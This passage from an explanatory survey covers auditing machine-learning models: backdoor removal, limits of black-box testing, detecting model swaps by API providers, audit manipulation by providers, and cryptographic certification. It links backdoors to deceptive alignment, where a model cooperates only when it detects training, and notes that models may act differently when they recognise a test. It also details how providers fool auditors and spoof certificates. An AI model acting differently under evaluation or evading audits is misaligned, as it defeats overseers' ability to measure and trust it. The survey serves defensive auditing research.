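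Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to stop when those signs are missing. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, since the inputs that trigger such behaviour need not be random. But a developer investigating its own model would have the whole training record, unlike the defender in the game.

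### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes neutralize a backdoor without first detecting it. One method is *smoothing*, which runs the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averages the outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this neutralizes backdoors that rely on input changes much smaller than the noise, provided that the true answers vary smoothly. However, a developer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. They can also corrupt the answers to every input near a chosen one, which barely affects average accuracy.

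*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with two of the same authors, avoids this weakness by querying the model far from the suspicious input. It builds on a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. In the digit task, the defender can find the answer for 2718 without querying the model on it. The defender draws a random string, such as 5064, and adds it to 2718 digit by digit without carrying, which gives 7772. The model classifies the digit sums of 5064 and 7772 as odd. Only an even sum added to an odd one gives an odd result, so the digit sum of 2718 must be even.

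Each of the two strings is completely random on its own. If the model is wrong on 1% of strings, the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 2%, even if an attacker chose all the wrong answers to target 2718. A majority vote over five rounds reduces the chance of a wrong result to below one in 10,000. The method needs only black-box access and works for every string, so it turns a measured average accuracy into a guarantee about each input. The defender can check the average accuracy on a few fresh cases before starting.

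The guarantee depends on knowing something about the *correct* answers, in this case how the answers for different strings are related. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the method to cases where the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs. For a nearly linear relationship among n quantities, the defender needs no new labelled data and the number of queries doesn't grow with n, but the corrected prediction can be about 20n times less precise than the model's usual ones. For another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, the defender can produce a complete clean model, sometimes much faster than any known way of training one from scratch.

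They also prove that no method of this kind works for every distribution. They call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems. The theorems assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known range. Nobody knows a rule that links the right decision on one loan application to the right decisions on random others, so the bank can't yet clean its model this way.

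## When deployment differs from the test

The bank's backdoored model passes its accuracy test because the inputs that trigger the backdoor almost never occur in ordinary data. Even without tampering, a model can pass its test and still work badly for customers whose inputs are rare in the test data. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, used by someone who drives only in a snowy region. A good test result can also mislead if the company serves its customers a different model from the one the auditor tested.

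### Failures that testing rarely meets

Srivastava compares two models that differ only on a set of trigger inputs, such as pictures with snow in them. Triggers make up at most a share ε of the test distribution and at least a share δ of the deployment distribution. One model does as well on triggers as on anything else, while the other's average loss (a score from 0 for right to 1 for wrong) is worse on them by L. The tester draws m random test cases, looks at the outputs, and estimates the model's average loss in deployment. For at least one of the two models, the estimate will be off by an expected amount of at least

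(δL/4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ.

Suppose snow appears in one test picture in 100,000 but in one deployment picture in ten. The first model is always right, and the second is wrong whenever there is snow. Then ε = 0.00001, δ = 0.1 and L = 1, and the second model's error rate in deployment is 10%. A test of 10,000 pictures has a 9.5% chance of including any snow. If it includes none, both models get a perfect score and the tester has to give them the same estimate. The formula gives 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023, so for one of the models the estimate is off by at least about 2.3 percentage points on average.

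The true figure is about twice that. A tester who sees a perfect score does best to estimate an error rate of 4.75%, which is off by 4.75 points on average whichever model is being tested.

After a perfect score on 10,000 cases, we can still be 95% confident that the failure rate on the test distribution is below 0.03%. The bound this gives for deployment depends on how much the two distributions differ. If no input is more than ten times as likely in deployment as in testing, the failure rate in deployment is at most ten times as high, or 0.3%. In the snow example the ratio is 10,000, so the bound is above 100% and rules nothing out.

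Testing more on the same distribution is an inefficient remedy. The tester would need about 300,000 random test pictures for a 95% chance of seeing snow, but only 29 random pictures from deployment. A tester who thinks of snow can look for pictures of it instead.

Srivastava's second theorem covers testers who choose their own queries in the light of earlier answers. To keep them from guessing where the failures are, the proof scatters the triggers with a random hash function, so that every new query has the same chance ε of hitting one. The bound is then

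(εL/4) · (1 − mε).

With 10,000 queries, L = 1 and ε = 0.0000125, the bound is about 0.000003. It is so small because the scattering also limits the triggers to an average share ε of deployment inputs, so there is very little risk for the tester to miss. When L = 1, the bound cannot exceed 1/(16m) for any ε. The paper's abstract concludes that no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate deployment risk when it expects to meet few triggers, but this theorem doesn't support such a strong conclusion for testers who choose their queries.

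A third theorem restores the large gap between testing and deployment with a *trapdoor function* f, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. Every input has two parts, x and π, and the model fails when f(π) = x. Random test inputs almost never satisfy this. In deployment, someone with the secret computes a matching π for each x, so the model fails every time. But a tester who could compute f would find a failure at once by picking any π and submitting it with f(π). The theorem therefore assumes the tester cannot compute f.

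Given that assumption, the trapdoor adds little. A model that fails whenever the input contains a random 128-bit password would be just as hard to catch. Even a tester with unlimited computing power would need an astronomical number of queries. The signature-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues is a stronger result because it stays hidden even from testers who can run the check themselves.

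The paper's most useful point is its simplest one, that random testing can't reveal failures on inputs that rarely appear in the test distribution. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds concern worst-case models and don't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. The proof of another theorem, on estimating risk with access to a model's internals, still contains abandoned calculations, so the theorem's constants deserve little trust.

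### Deployment inputs without answers

If the auditor can collect inputs from deployment and find the right answers, ordinary sampling works again, with deployment as the stated distribution. But the inputs often arrive long before the answers. A hospital has this month's scans but may not learn for a year which patients had cancer.

Older results use such unlabelled inputs to bound a model's error in deployment. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, summarize them before proposing an alternative. Take a family of models that includes the audited model f. For a test distribution D and a deployment distribution D′, one standard form of the bound is

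error of f on D′ ≤ error of f on D + disc + λ.

The *discrepancy*, disc, is the largest difference between how often any two models in the family disagree on D and how often the same two disagree on D′. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors on D and D′ that any single model in the family achieves.

To see why this holds, let g be the model that achieves λ. The error of f on D′ is at most the error of g on D′ plus the rate at which f and g disagree on D′. That rate is at most disc plus the rate at which they disagree on D, which is at most the sum of their errors on D. Combining these bounds gives the formula.

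In the digit task, model B was always right and model C was wrong on strings beginning with 00. Those strings made up 1% of the test distribution but half of the strings in the office where C was deployed. If the family contains only B and C, the discrepancy is 50% − 1% = 49%. An auditor can measure this by running both models on the office's strings, without knowing any right answers. Because B is right everywhere, λ is zero. The bound for C is then 1% + 49% = 50%, exactly its error rate in the office. The bound for B is 0% + 49% = 49%, although B makes no mistakes.

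For larger families, the discrepancy is hard to compute. According to Klivans and colleagues, all known algorithms take exponential time even for decision trees and half-spaces (thresholds on a weighted sum of attributes). The family a large language model belongs to is also so flexible that it may contain two models that agree on all test inputs and disagree on most deployment inputs, in which case the discrepancy would be close to 100%.

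Klivans and colleagues get around the computation by allowing the algorithm to refuse. In their framework, *testable learning with distribution shift*, a learner receives labelled examples from D and unlabelled inputs from D′. It either returns a model or declines to return one, and it has to meet two conditions:

- If it returns a model, that model's error on D′ is below a chosen level, with high probability.
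- If the inputs in D′ have the same distribution as those in D, it returns a model, with high probability.

Nothing restricts D′ in advance. The second condition rules out a learner that always refuses.

For example, suppose a patient has a disease exactly when a single blood value exceeds an unknown threshold. In the labelled data, everyone with a value of 6.9 or less is healthy and everyone with 7.1 or more is ill, so the threshold lies between those values. The learner picks 7.0 and looks at the blood values from a new hospital. If only 0.5% of them fall between 6.9 and 7.1, the learner's rule is wrong on at most 0.5% of these patients, even though nobody has diagnosed them yet. If 30% fall in that range, the learner refuses.

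With many attributes, the region of doubt can be too large for this method. Klivans and colleagues' learner then compares *moments*, which are averages of products of a few attributes at a time, and refuses if the moments of D and D′ don't match. If they match, it fits a polynomial to the labelled data. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments and must be nearly the same on D′ as on D. Therefore, if the correct rule lies between two polynomials that are close together, a polynomial that stays close to the right answers on D also stays close on D′.

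This gives reasonably fast algorithms for half-spaces, decision trees and some other simple families when the attributes in D follow a bell curve or are independent fair coin tosses. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks, with a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with one hidden layer, under conditions on the training distribution. For some other families, learning is still slow even though the algorithm may refuse. Klivans and colleagues prove that learning a rule which can only switch from "no" to "yes" as attributes increase takes time exponential in the number of attributes in this framework, while in ordinary learning the exponent is only about the square root of that number.

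They also prove that no such learner can avoid an error on the order of λ. If a bank changes its lending policy, the right decisions change but the applications look the same as before, so no test on the applications alone can detect the change.

These algorithms train new models and don't certify someone else's, but an auditor can use a certified model as a reference. If the certified model is wrong on at most 2% of deployment inputs and the company's model agrees with it on 97% of them, the company's model is wrong on at most 5%. This comparison needs only black-box access to the company's model. It is of limited use for a general-purpose language model, because nobody has a simple rule that does the same job.

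### Checking which model is answering

A provider can save money by storing a model's weights with fewer bits (*quantization*) or by sending some requests to a cheaper model. If 10% of requests go to a model that is right 80% of the time instead of 94%, average accuracy falls by 1.4 percentage points. To detect that drop four times out of five, an auditor would need about 2,400 new graded cases, even if they knew the 94% figure exactly.

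Comparing the text of the answers can take far fewer queries than comparing scores. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) uses a *two-sample test*, a test of whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. One set contains answers from a trusted copy of the model, and the other contains the provider's answers to the same prompts, so nobody has to grade the answers.

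The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same character or token. For each prompt, the test computes

average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the provider's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

Suppose the trusted copy answers "cat" and "car" while the provider's model answers "dog" and "dot". The two answers within each set match in two positions. Across the sets, only "cat" and "dot" match, in one position, so the average over the four pairs is 0.25. The statistic is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.25 = 3.5. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to zero. To see how large it can get by chance, the auditor repeatedly draws both sets from the trusted copy, or shuffles the existing answers between the two sets.

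Gao and colleagues tried this on 25 prompts, each an instruction to continue a Wikipedia passage, with ten answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real change) was 77.4% across several kinds of quantization and a hidden watermark. Many providers return only characters, not tokens, which makes detection harder. When comparing characters, the test still detected every swap between unrelated models, but it detected a swap between two sizes of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time and one form of quantization only 7% of the time.

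They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test flagged 11 endpoints, including all of Perplexity's, one of which was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Every endpoint from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. Liang is a co-founder of Together, which did not see the results before publication.

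A flagged endpoint is not necessarily less accurate. On a programming test, the distance between two endpoints' answers explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. Two models can phrase the same correct solution differently, or fail in different ways. A pass doesn't guarantee equal accuracy either, because the similarity measure can miss some differences.

Repeating the same prompt ten times may also attract a provider's attention. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that can work with one answer per prompt. The auditor generates many answers on a local copy of the model, scores these and the provider's answer by how predictable their words are to the local model, and notes where the provider's answer ranks. If the provider runs the same model in the same way, every rank is equally likely. The paper's experiments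 didn't include a provider who knew the method and could send revealing prompts to the genuine model.

### Honest differences in how providers run a model

Providers who run the right model still choose their own settings. They may add standing instructions, discourage repetition, or change the *temperature*, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. All of these change the answers, so a test that expects an exact match will report a mismatch even though the model is the right one.

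*API-TAIL* (2026) reports that allowing for such settings makes the earlier tests much weaker. In its main comparisons, a provider sent 10% of 200 requests to a substitute model. Adapted versions of the rank-based test and of Gao and colleagues' test never detected the substitution when their thresholds were high enough to tolerate a range of honest settings. A separate check that used ten answers per prompt, as Gao and colleagues had, also failed to detect it.

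The paper's own method relies on the fact that settings shift all of a provider's answers together, while a substitute model affects only some of them. It uses the claimed model's weights to measure the surprise of each token, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. For a whole answer, the score is

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

The auditor adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores of the 200 answers balance around zero, then counts the answers with z above 3. If the scores followed a bell curve exactly, an honest provider would average about 0.3 such answers in 200. The auditor sets the actual threshold by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 settings an honest provider might use.

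The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 real endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model. The table gives detection rates for endpoints advertised as serving Qwen3.8-27B, with 200 requests under a typical user's settings.

| Substitute model | 10% of requests substituted | 25% of requests substituted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 7% |
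| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows are for the same older model on two platforms, so the substitute's settings can matter as much as its weights. The requests in one audit cost less than 16 cents.

Given these results, some of the 11 endpoints that failed in 2024 may have been running the right weights with unusual settings. Gao and colleagues allowed for two levels of numerical precision but not for the other settings.

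*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also tries to distinguish model swaps from changes in settings. With 80 requests, its audit flagged a different base model 78% of the time and a small change in temperature 8% of the time. It also flagged 61% of changes in *reasoning effort*, the amount of step-by-step work a model does before answering. Those flags may be useful to an auditor interested in accuracy, since less reasoning can mean more mistakes.

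An auditor of a closed model has no trusted copy to run, so they can't use the rank-based test or *API-TAIL*. They can still use Gao and colleagues' test, because the trusted set can be answers collected earlier from the same interface. An auditor could store a few hundred answers on the day of the audit, and a customer could later check whether the interface still gives similar ones. The choice of prompts matters. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (Helm, Ohata and Priebe, 2026) studies how to classify models from their answers alone. It gives a bound on the chance of doing no better than guessing. The bound falls exponentially with the number of queries, at a rate that depends on how well the queries separate the models.

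### Providers who recognize the auditor

Stored audit answers don't help if the auditor never saw the model that customers use. A provider that recognizes the auditor's account or questions can answer them with special care. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public ad library for scam advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked their search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the advertisements that came up, without checking advertisers systematically.

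A provider can also answer the audit honestly and change the model afterwards. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) study a provider who must keep giving the same answers to the audit questions, because the auditor might ask them again, but can otherwise switch to any model in a declared family. They ask whether choosing the questions carefully can limit the harm from such a switch.

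Black-box testing can't establish the deployed model's accuracy if the provider can switch models after the test and the model family is flexible enough to produce any set of answers. In the digit task, suppose an auditor tests 1,000 of the 10,000 strings and the model gets them all right. The provider can then switch to a model that is right on those 1,000 and wrong on the other 9,000, so its population accuracy is 10%. The provider can do this whichever 1,000 strings the auditor picked.

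Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the difference between two groups' acceptance rates, which can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. After the audit, the range of differences still open to the provider has width

2 − (share of group 1 in the audit + share of group 2 in the audit).

An audit that covers 10% of each group leaves a range of 1.8 out of a possible 2. Only the number of questions from each group matters, so no strategy can beat random sampling. A similar limit holds for more realistic families, whose models can fit any moderately large set of answers and still be accurate elsewhere. In experiments on three datasets, with audits covering 10% of the data, linear models left the provider little room on the two larger datasets. The most flexible models left almost the whole range open on two of the three.

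The result is consistent with Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a model that stays fixed. Here the provider picks the new model after seeing the questions, so they no longer provide an independent test of it. An auditor who later tests the new model with new random questions gets a valid estimate for it. Access to the weights would not prevent the switch unless something, such as a cryptographic commitment, tied the provider to those weights.

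An auditor who knows some of the right answers can sometimes detect altered ones. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) consider a provider that changes a few answers so that two groups' acceptance rates look equal. The auditor has a labelled dataset and becomes suspicious if the answers contain more mistakes than a good model would make. If the provider knows this dataset and how many mistakes the auditor will tolerate, it can always find answers that look both fair and accurate enough. The auditor therefore has to keep the dataset private.

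Even then, the provider can hide its changes among the mistakes that any unaltered model makes. In experiments with photographs and US census data, providers could often conceal a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When Garcia Bourrée and colleagues increased the audit from 100 cases to 5,000, the difference that a provider could hide shrank to zero for recognizing smiles, an easy task, but not in the other three settings.

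This defence works because faking fairness usually makes answers less accurate, so it fails when the provider wants to fake accuracy. If the provider sends the auditor's questions to a better and more expensive model, the answers will contain fewer mistakes than usual, and checking them against a private answer key will only show that they are right.

An auditor can expose such a provider by sending some of the same questions through ordinary customer accounts and applying a two-sample test to the two sets of answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues use a version of this for fairness. They first show that a provider needs to change only a few answers to hide a disparity. In an audit of 400 people, split evenly between two groups, changing two answers hides a difference of one percentage point. If the auditor already knows what customers see for five of these people, chosen at random, the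 chance that the five include a changed answer is only 2.5%.

The paper proposes having the provider answer a larger set of questions, say 2,000, before the auditor picks 400 of them. An encryption method called *private information retrieval* lets the auditor fetch those 400 answers without revealing which ones. The provider then has to change answers throughout the larger set, including extra ones in case the auditor's sample contains few of the changes. By the paper's formula, 220 changes are enough for a 95% chance of passing, and five known cases would catch such a provider 44% of the time. In tests on three real datasets, hiding the selection often roughly doubled the detection rate.

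These rates may be too optimistic, because the formula gives a number of changes that is enough for the provider but not the smallest that would work. A provider willing to accept an even chance of passing would need only about ten changes in 2,000, the same proportion as two in 400.

Hiding the selection also does little to stop a provider from answering all 2,000 questions with a better model, though it makes doing so more expensive. The auditor still needs some answers that the provider gave without suspecting an audit, which means using accounts and questions that look like a customer's. Natural-looking questions also help because models themselves can sometimes distinguish a test from real use and behave differently, as Srivastava notes.

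## What the model's owner can prove without publishing the model

An auditor who works alone has to grade every test case and can't be sure that customers get the model that was tested. An owner who cooperates can do most of the grading, prove that a hidden model achieved a stated score, or let the auditor examine the model under supervision. The auditor doesn't have to take the owner's word for the result in any of these arrangements, but each one depends on assumptions that someone has to check.

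### Letting the owner do most of the grading

In an *interactive proof*, someone with few resources checks a claim by exchanging messages with the person making it, who has many resources and may be lying. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) applies this idea to average accuracy. In its simplest protocol, the owner fixes the model and claims an accuracy. The auditor then draws random inputs and sends them to the owner, who runs the model on all of them, grades the answers and reports each result. The auditor checks that the results match the claimed accuracy and regrades a few cases picked at random.

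Suppose the auditor wants to accept a model that is right 94% of the time and reject one that is right 92% of the time. The gap g between these accuracies is 0.02. Ignoring constant factors, the owner has to grade 1/g² = 2,500 cases and the auditor only 1/g = 50.

The auditor needs to check only a small share of the cases because inflating the score requires many false results. If the model got 2,300 of the 2,500 cases right and the owner reports 2,350, at least 50 of the reported results are false. Regrading 50 random cases has a 64% chance of exposing at least one of them, and regrading 150 has a 95% chance.

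The constant factors are large, though. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sample of 2,500 cases has a margin of error of 2.7 points, which is more than the two-point gap between a 92% model and a 94% model. With about 74,000 cases the margin is half a point, so the 92% model will probably get at most 92.5% of the sample right and the 94% model at least 93.5%. To pass off the worse model as the better one, the owner then has to falsify at least 1% of the results, and 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a false one. An auditor working alone could tell the two models apart with about 18,400 graded cases. Cooperation therefore cuts the auditor's grading about sixtyfold but makes the total amount of grading four times as large. Couteau and colleagues think it reasonable for the owner to do the extra grading, since the owner benefits from a good result.

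The auditor still has to collect all 74,000 inputs. Couteau and colleagues prove that every protocol needs at least about 1/g² fresh inputs from a real population, unless accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose a loan model is always right on routine applications and always wrong on unusual ones. Its accuracy is 94% if unusual applications make up 6% of the population and 92% if they make up 8%. Even if the owner knows everything about the model, the auditor has to find out how common unusual applications are. A sample from the owner is no evidence of that, because the owner could have picked the applications. The protocol therefore helps most when inputs are easy to collect but hard to grade.

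### Synthetic inputs and disagreements over grading

The auditor has even less work to do if a public program generates the test inputs from random numbers. Everyone first fixes the model, the program and the grading rules, and a later lottery draw supplies the random numbers. The owner grades the test set once, and any number of auditors can each check it with about 1/g evaluations. Testing 100 criteria takes little more than twice as many cases as testing one.

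With this arrangement, the owner doesn't have to send all the results. Suppose the model got five of eight cases right and the owner claims seven. The owner has to split the claim between the first four cases and the last four, for instance as four and three. The auditor has secretly picked one of the eight cases and asks the owner to split the claim for the half that contains it, and so on down to a single result. The numbers have to add up at every step, so at least two of the eight single results must be false, and the auditor has at least a 25% chance of ending at one of them. For 74,000 cases, each such check takes about 17 splits.

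The certificate then covers only the synthetic distribution. Let τ be the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the synthetic and real distributions give to any event. The model's real accuracy can differ from its synthetic accuracy by as much as τ. For a subgroup that makes up a share β of the synthetic inputs, the difference can be as large as

2τ / (β − τ).

With τ = 0.1% and β = 2%, that is 10.5 percentage points. The protocol does not measure τ, and measuring it may take a large sample of real data.

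The owner and the auditor may also grade the same answer differently. Couteau and colleagues have a protocol for this, but it works only if the gap g is more than twice the average disagreement. With a gap of two points, the two sides would have to agree on more than 99% of cases. If they disagree on 0.5%, the formulas in the proof require about 1.75 million cases from the owner and 26,000 from the auditor, at a 5% error rate. Without any help, the auditor would need only 18,400. Smaller numbers may work in practice, but judging by these figures, the method seems to suit questions with clear answers much better than free text.

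### Proving that a model is nearly the best of its kind

Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff proposed a related idea, *PAC verification*, in 2021. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard definition of successful learning.) As Couteau and colleagues summarize it, the auditor wants to know whether a model h is nearly as good as the best model in some family H:

error of h ≤ α × (smallest error of any model in H) + ε.

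Suppose the best linear rule for predicting a disease is wrong 10% of the time. With α = 1 and ε = 2%, a rule that is wrong 12% of the time passes. If the best rule were wrong 40% of the time, a rule that is wrong 42% of the time would also pass. PAC verification can therefore approve an inaccurate model if no model in the family is much better. An ordinary accuracy test can establish that a model is right 88% of the time, but not whether a better one exists.

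Finding the best model in a family may take abilities that the auditor lacks. In one version of the problem, the auditor has only random labelled examples, while the owner can get the correct label for any input. The auditor asks the owner for labels, choosing the inputs so that it can check some of the replies against examples it already has. The family must be stated in advance, and it is unclear which family would be useful for a large language model.

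### Proving a score without showing the model

These protocols require the model to stay fixed, but the owner could switch models once the test inputs arrive. A *commitment* prevents this. The owner combines the model's file with a long random string, then computes and publishes a short fingerprint of the result. Nobody can feasibly learn anything about the model from the fingerprint, and the owner can't feasibly find a second model with the same one.

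A *zero-knowledge proof* can then establish a statement about the hidden model, such as "I know a model that matches this fingerprint and gets at least 94% of these test cases right", while revealing nothing else. The classic example uses a map. The owner claims to know how to colour it with three colours so that neighbouring regions always differ. In each round:

1. The owner swaps the three colours around at random and commits to the colour of every region.
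2. The auditor picks one border.
3. The owner opens the commitments for the two regions on either side, and the auditor checks that the colours differ.

The auditor sees only two different random colours and learns nothing about the rest of the map. If the owner has no valid colouring, at least one border has the same colour on both sides. On a map with 1,000 borders, each round has at least a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the false claim, and the owner's chance of passing 7,000 rounds is below one in 1,000.

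This method works for any statement with a checkable proof, because a computer can translate the statement into a map that the owner can colour only by knowing such a proof. The map for a statement about a neural network would be enormous, so practical systems apply the same principle with more efficient methods.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how an insurance company could use these tools. The company commits to its claims model, proves the model's accuracy to an auditor, and later issues every decision with a proof that the committed model made it. A customer could then rule out a switch to a cheaper model without seeing the weights.

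The main obstacle is computing time, which typically grows with the number of test cases. If proving one answer took a minute, proving 40,000 would take four weeks. Spot checks could shorten this. The owner would commit to the model, report all the results, and then prove only 300 answers that the auditor picks, which would take five hours. Couteau and colleagues consider linking their protocols with cryptographic proofs one of the most important directions for future work.

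### When a valid certificate misleads

A zero-knowledge proof covers only the test cases named in its statement. An owner who sees those cases before committing to a model can build one that does well on them and badly on everything else, like the lookup table in the digit task. Luck and colleagues produced models that could be validly certified as more than 99% accurate but were right on less than 30% of fresh cases from the same distribution. Most of their experiments used decision trees, but early results suggest that neural networks are vulnerable too.

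They also examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Several of the papers don't specify when the owner learns the test cases but suggest using public datasets, which the owner would know in advance. The cryptography in these schemes is sound, but it proves that the model did well on a particular list of cases, and a customer wants to know how it will do on others.

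Adding a proof that the owner trained the model correctly to the certificate doesn't solve the problem, because the owner can prepare the training data to produce the desired result. Adding a standard statistical comparison of the training data with the test data doesn't solve it either, because Luck and colleagues show that an owner can pass it.

The remedy is for the owner to commit to the model before the auditor draws random test cases, and then prove the model's score on those cases. The model can no longer depend on the test cases, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again. For example, an auditor who wants an error rate of at most 6% can draw 40,000 cases and accept a measured error of up to 7%. A model that meets the standard then has less than a 0.1% chance of failing, and a model with an error rate above 8% has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. Doubling these one-point margins reduces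 the sample to 10,000 cases.

The owner learns the test cases during the proof, so the auditor needs new ones for each new model. The auditor also has to get the right answers from a source the owner doesn't control, because the proof doesn't check whether those answers are correct.

### Proofs about training

A *proof of training* shows that a committed model was produced by running a stated training program on a committed dataset. It does not show that the model is accurate, but it could help with other questions, such as contamination. An owner who has proved which data went into training could also prove that none of it contains a given test question, whereas the usual contamination tests rely on guesswork. The program's random numbers have to come from someone other than the developer, because a developer who chooses them can plant a backdoor in some kinds of model.

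Step-by-step proofs of training are far too slow for large models. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, estimate that such a proof for VGG-11, trained for 150 passes through the data, would take 118,671 hours, or about 13.5 years. VGG-11 is an image classifier from 2014 with at most about 130 million weights, and the largest language models have thousands of times as many.

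Tan and colleagues propose certifying a property of the finished model instead. It is based on *sharpness*, which measures how much the training loss can rise when someone changes the weights slightly:

sharpness of w = max over small changes e of [ L(w + e) − L(w) ].

Here w is the list of weights and L is the average loss on the training data. Suppose two models each have a single weight, and L is w² for the first and 100w² for the second. Moving the weight by 0.1 from its best value, zero, raises L by 0.01 in the first model and by 1 in the second, so the second is much sharper. In many experiments, less sharp models have done better on new data.

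A single measurement of sharpness can mislead because the loss may be sharp on some examples but flat on average, or the model may sit in a small flat spot surrounded by steep slopes. To measure what they call *directional sharpness*, Tan and colleagues therefore make a series of small changes to the weights, each based on a different random batch of training examples, and record the sharpness after each change. If the surroundings are flat, the values stay stable.

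In experiments, this measure tracked accuracy on new data better than earlier versions of sharpness. It also detected overfitted and backdoored models that ordinary test accuracy did not reveal. A zero-knowledge proof of the measure for VGG-11 takes about 89 minutes, roughly 80,000 times faster than the estimate for proving the whole training run.

The certificate is still indirect evidence about accuracy. Tan and colleagues prove that their measure is connected to stability under small changes to the weights, but its connection to accuracy on new data is empirical. If the assumptions behind the strong spoofing theorem hold, the measure also can't be a universal test for spoofed models.

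The certificate also requires that someone has authenticated the training data, so that the owner can't invent or alter it, as Luck and colleagues' attack does. A hospital consortium that signs its own records might meet this condition, but a company that collects text from the web would find it much harder because it chooses what to include. If fresh test cases are available, measuring accuracy on them is simpler and tests generalization directly.

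### Secure hardware

A *secure enclave* is an area of a processor that other programs on the machine can't read. The owner loads the encrypted weights into it and the auditor loads the test cases. The processor runs the model and outputs a score, with a signed statement identifying the program and weights that produced it. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists enclaves among the technical safeguards that could protect a company's secrets during an outside evaluation.

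The processor runs the model almost as usual, without turning every multiplication into part of a proof, so enclaves are much more practical than zero-knowledge proofs for large models. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose key authenticates the signed statements, and assume that nobody has broken the chip's protections. That second assumption is harder to justify when the chip is in the owner's own building. The model also has to be fixed before the owner learns the test cases, since otherwise the owner could load one built to pass them.

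### The case for opening the model to auditors

All these methods prove statements chosen in advance. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors also need to look for problems nobody has thought of, and that this requires access to the weights and to records of how the company built the model.

One reason is speed. Auditors who look for inputs that cause mistakes often use the *gradient*, which indicates how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output. With the model's weights, calculating the gradient takes about as long as running the model a few times. Without them, an auditor who sees numerical scores can estimate it by changing one part of the input at a time. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so this takes about 150,000 queries. More efficient black-box searches exist, but Casper and colleagues describe many of them as indirect or inefficient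 versions of white-box methods. Auditors and researchers found some of the best attacks on closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, by using the weights of open models to search for inputs that also worked on the closed ones.

Auditors with the weights can also alter the model. Developers often train a model not to display certain abilities, and a little further training can bring them back. This helps auditors find dangerous abilities but is less relevant to the accuracy of the model customers use.

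The most ambitious argument is that reading a model can help establish that it is correct on every input. Casper and colleagues say that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. These assumptions are mild for average accuracy but much stronger for correctness on every input. In the digit task, anyone who reads model B's code can see that it adds the digits, and so knows that it is right on all 10,000 strings without testing any. Researchers have explained in comparable detail how some networks perform simple tasks, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that doing this for large models is an unsolved problem.

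Partial understanding of a model may still be useful. Suppose an auditor worries that a model changes its answers to suit the user's politics. Testing can show only that this didn't happen in the conversations the auditor tried. Showing that the model's internal state contains no trace of the user's politics would be stronger evidence. In practice, the auditor would train a classifier to look for that trace, and if it found nothing, the classifier might simply not have been good enough.

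Records of training and earlier tests help an auditor narrow the search for groups on which the model fails. If an unrepresentative group of people labelled the training data, the auditor knows which subgroups to examine first. If the company has already tested the model thoroughly in English, the auditor can spend the budget on other languages.

The table compares what two kinds of access do for the problems in earlier sections.

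| Problem | With the weights | With training data and company records |
|---|---|---|
| Chance error in measured accuracy | No change | No change |
| Test questions that leaked into training | Better measurements, but still no comparable model trained without the questions | The auditor can search for copies, though paraphrases are harder to find |
| A spoofed model, when no fresh cases are available | No efficient general test exists, if the cryptographic assumptions hold | Training data doesn't help, but the program from before obfuscation would |
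| An unknown group on which the model fails | Faster searches, without a guarantee | Clues about where to look |
| A hidden backdoor | Some are visible in the code and others are undetectable | May reveal poisoned examples, but not tampering with the weights |
| Deployment inputs that differ from the test | No change | Usage records show what customers send |
| A different model in deployment | The auditor can compare customers' answers with a trusted copy | Little help |

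So deeper access mostly helps auditors find faults, not measure accuracy more precisely.

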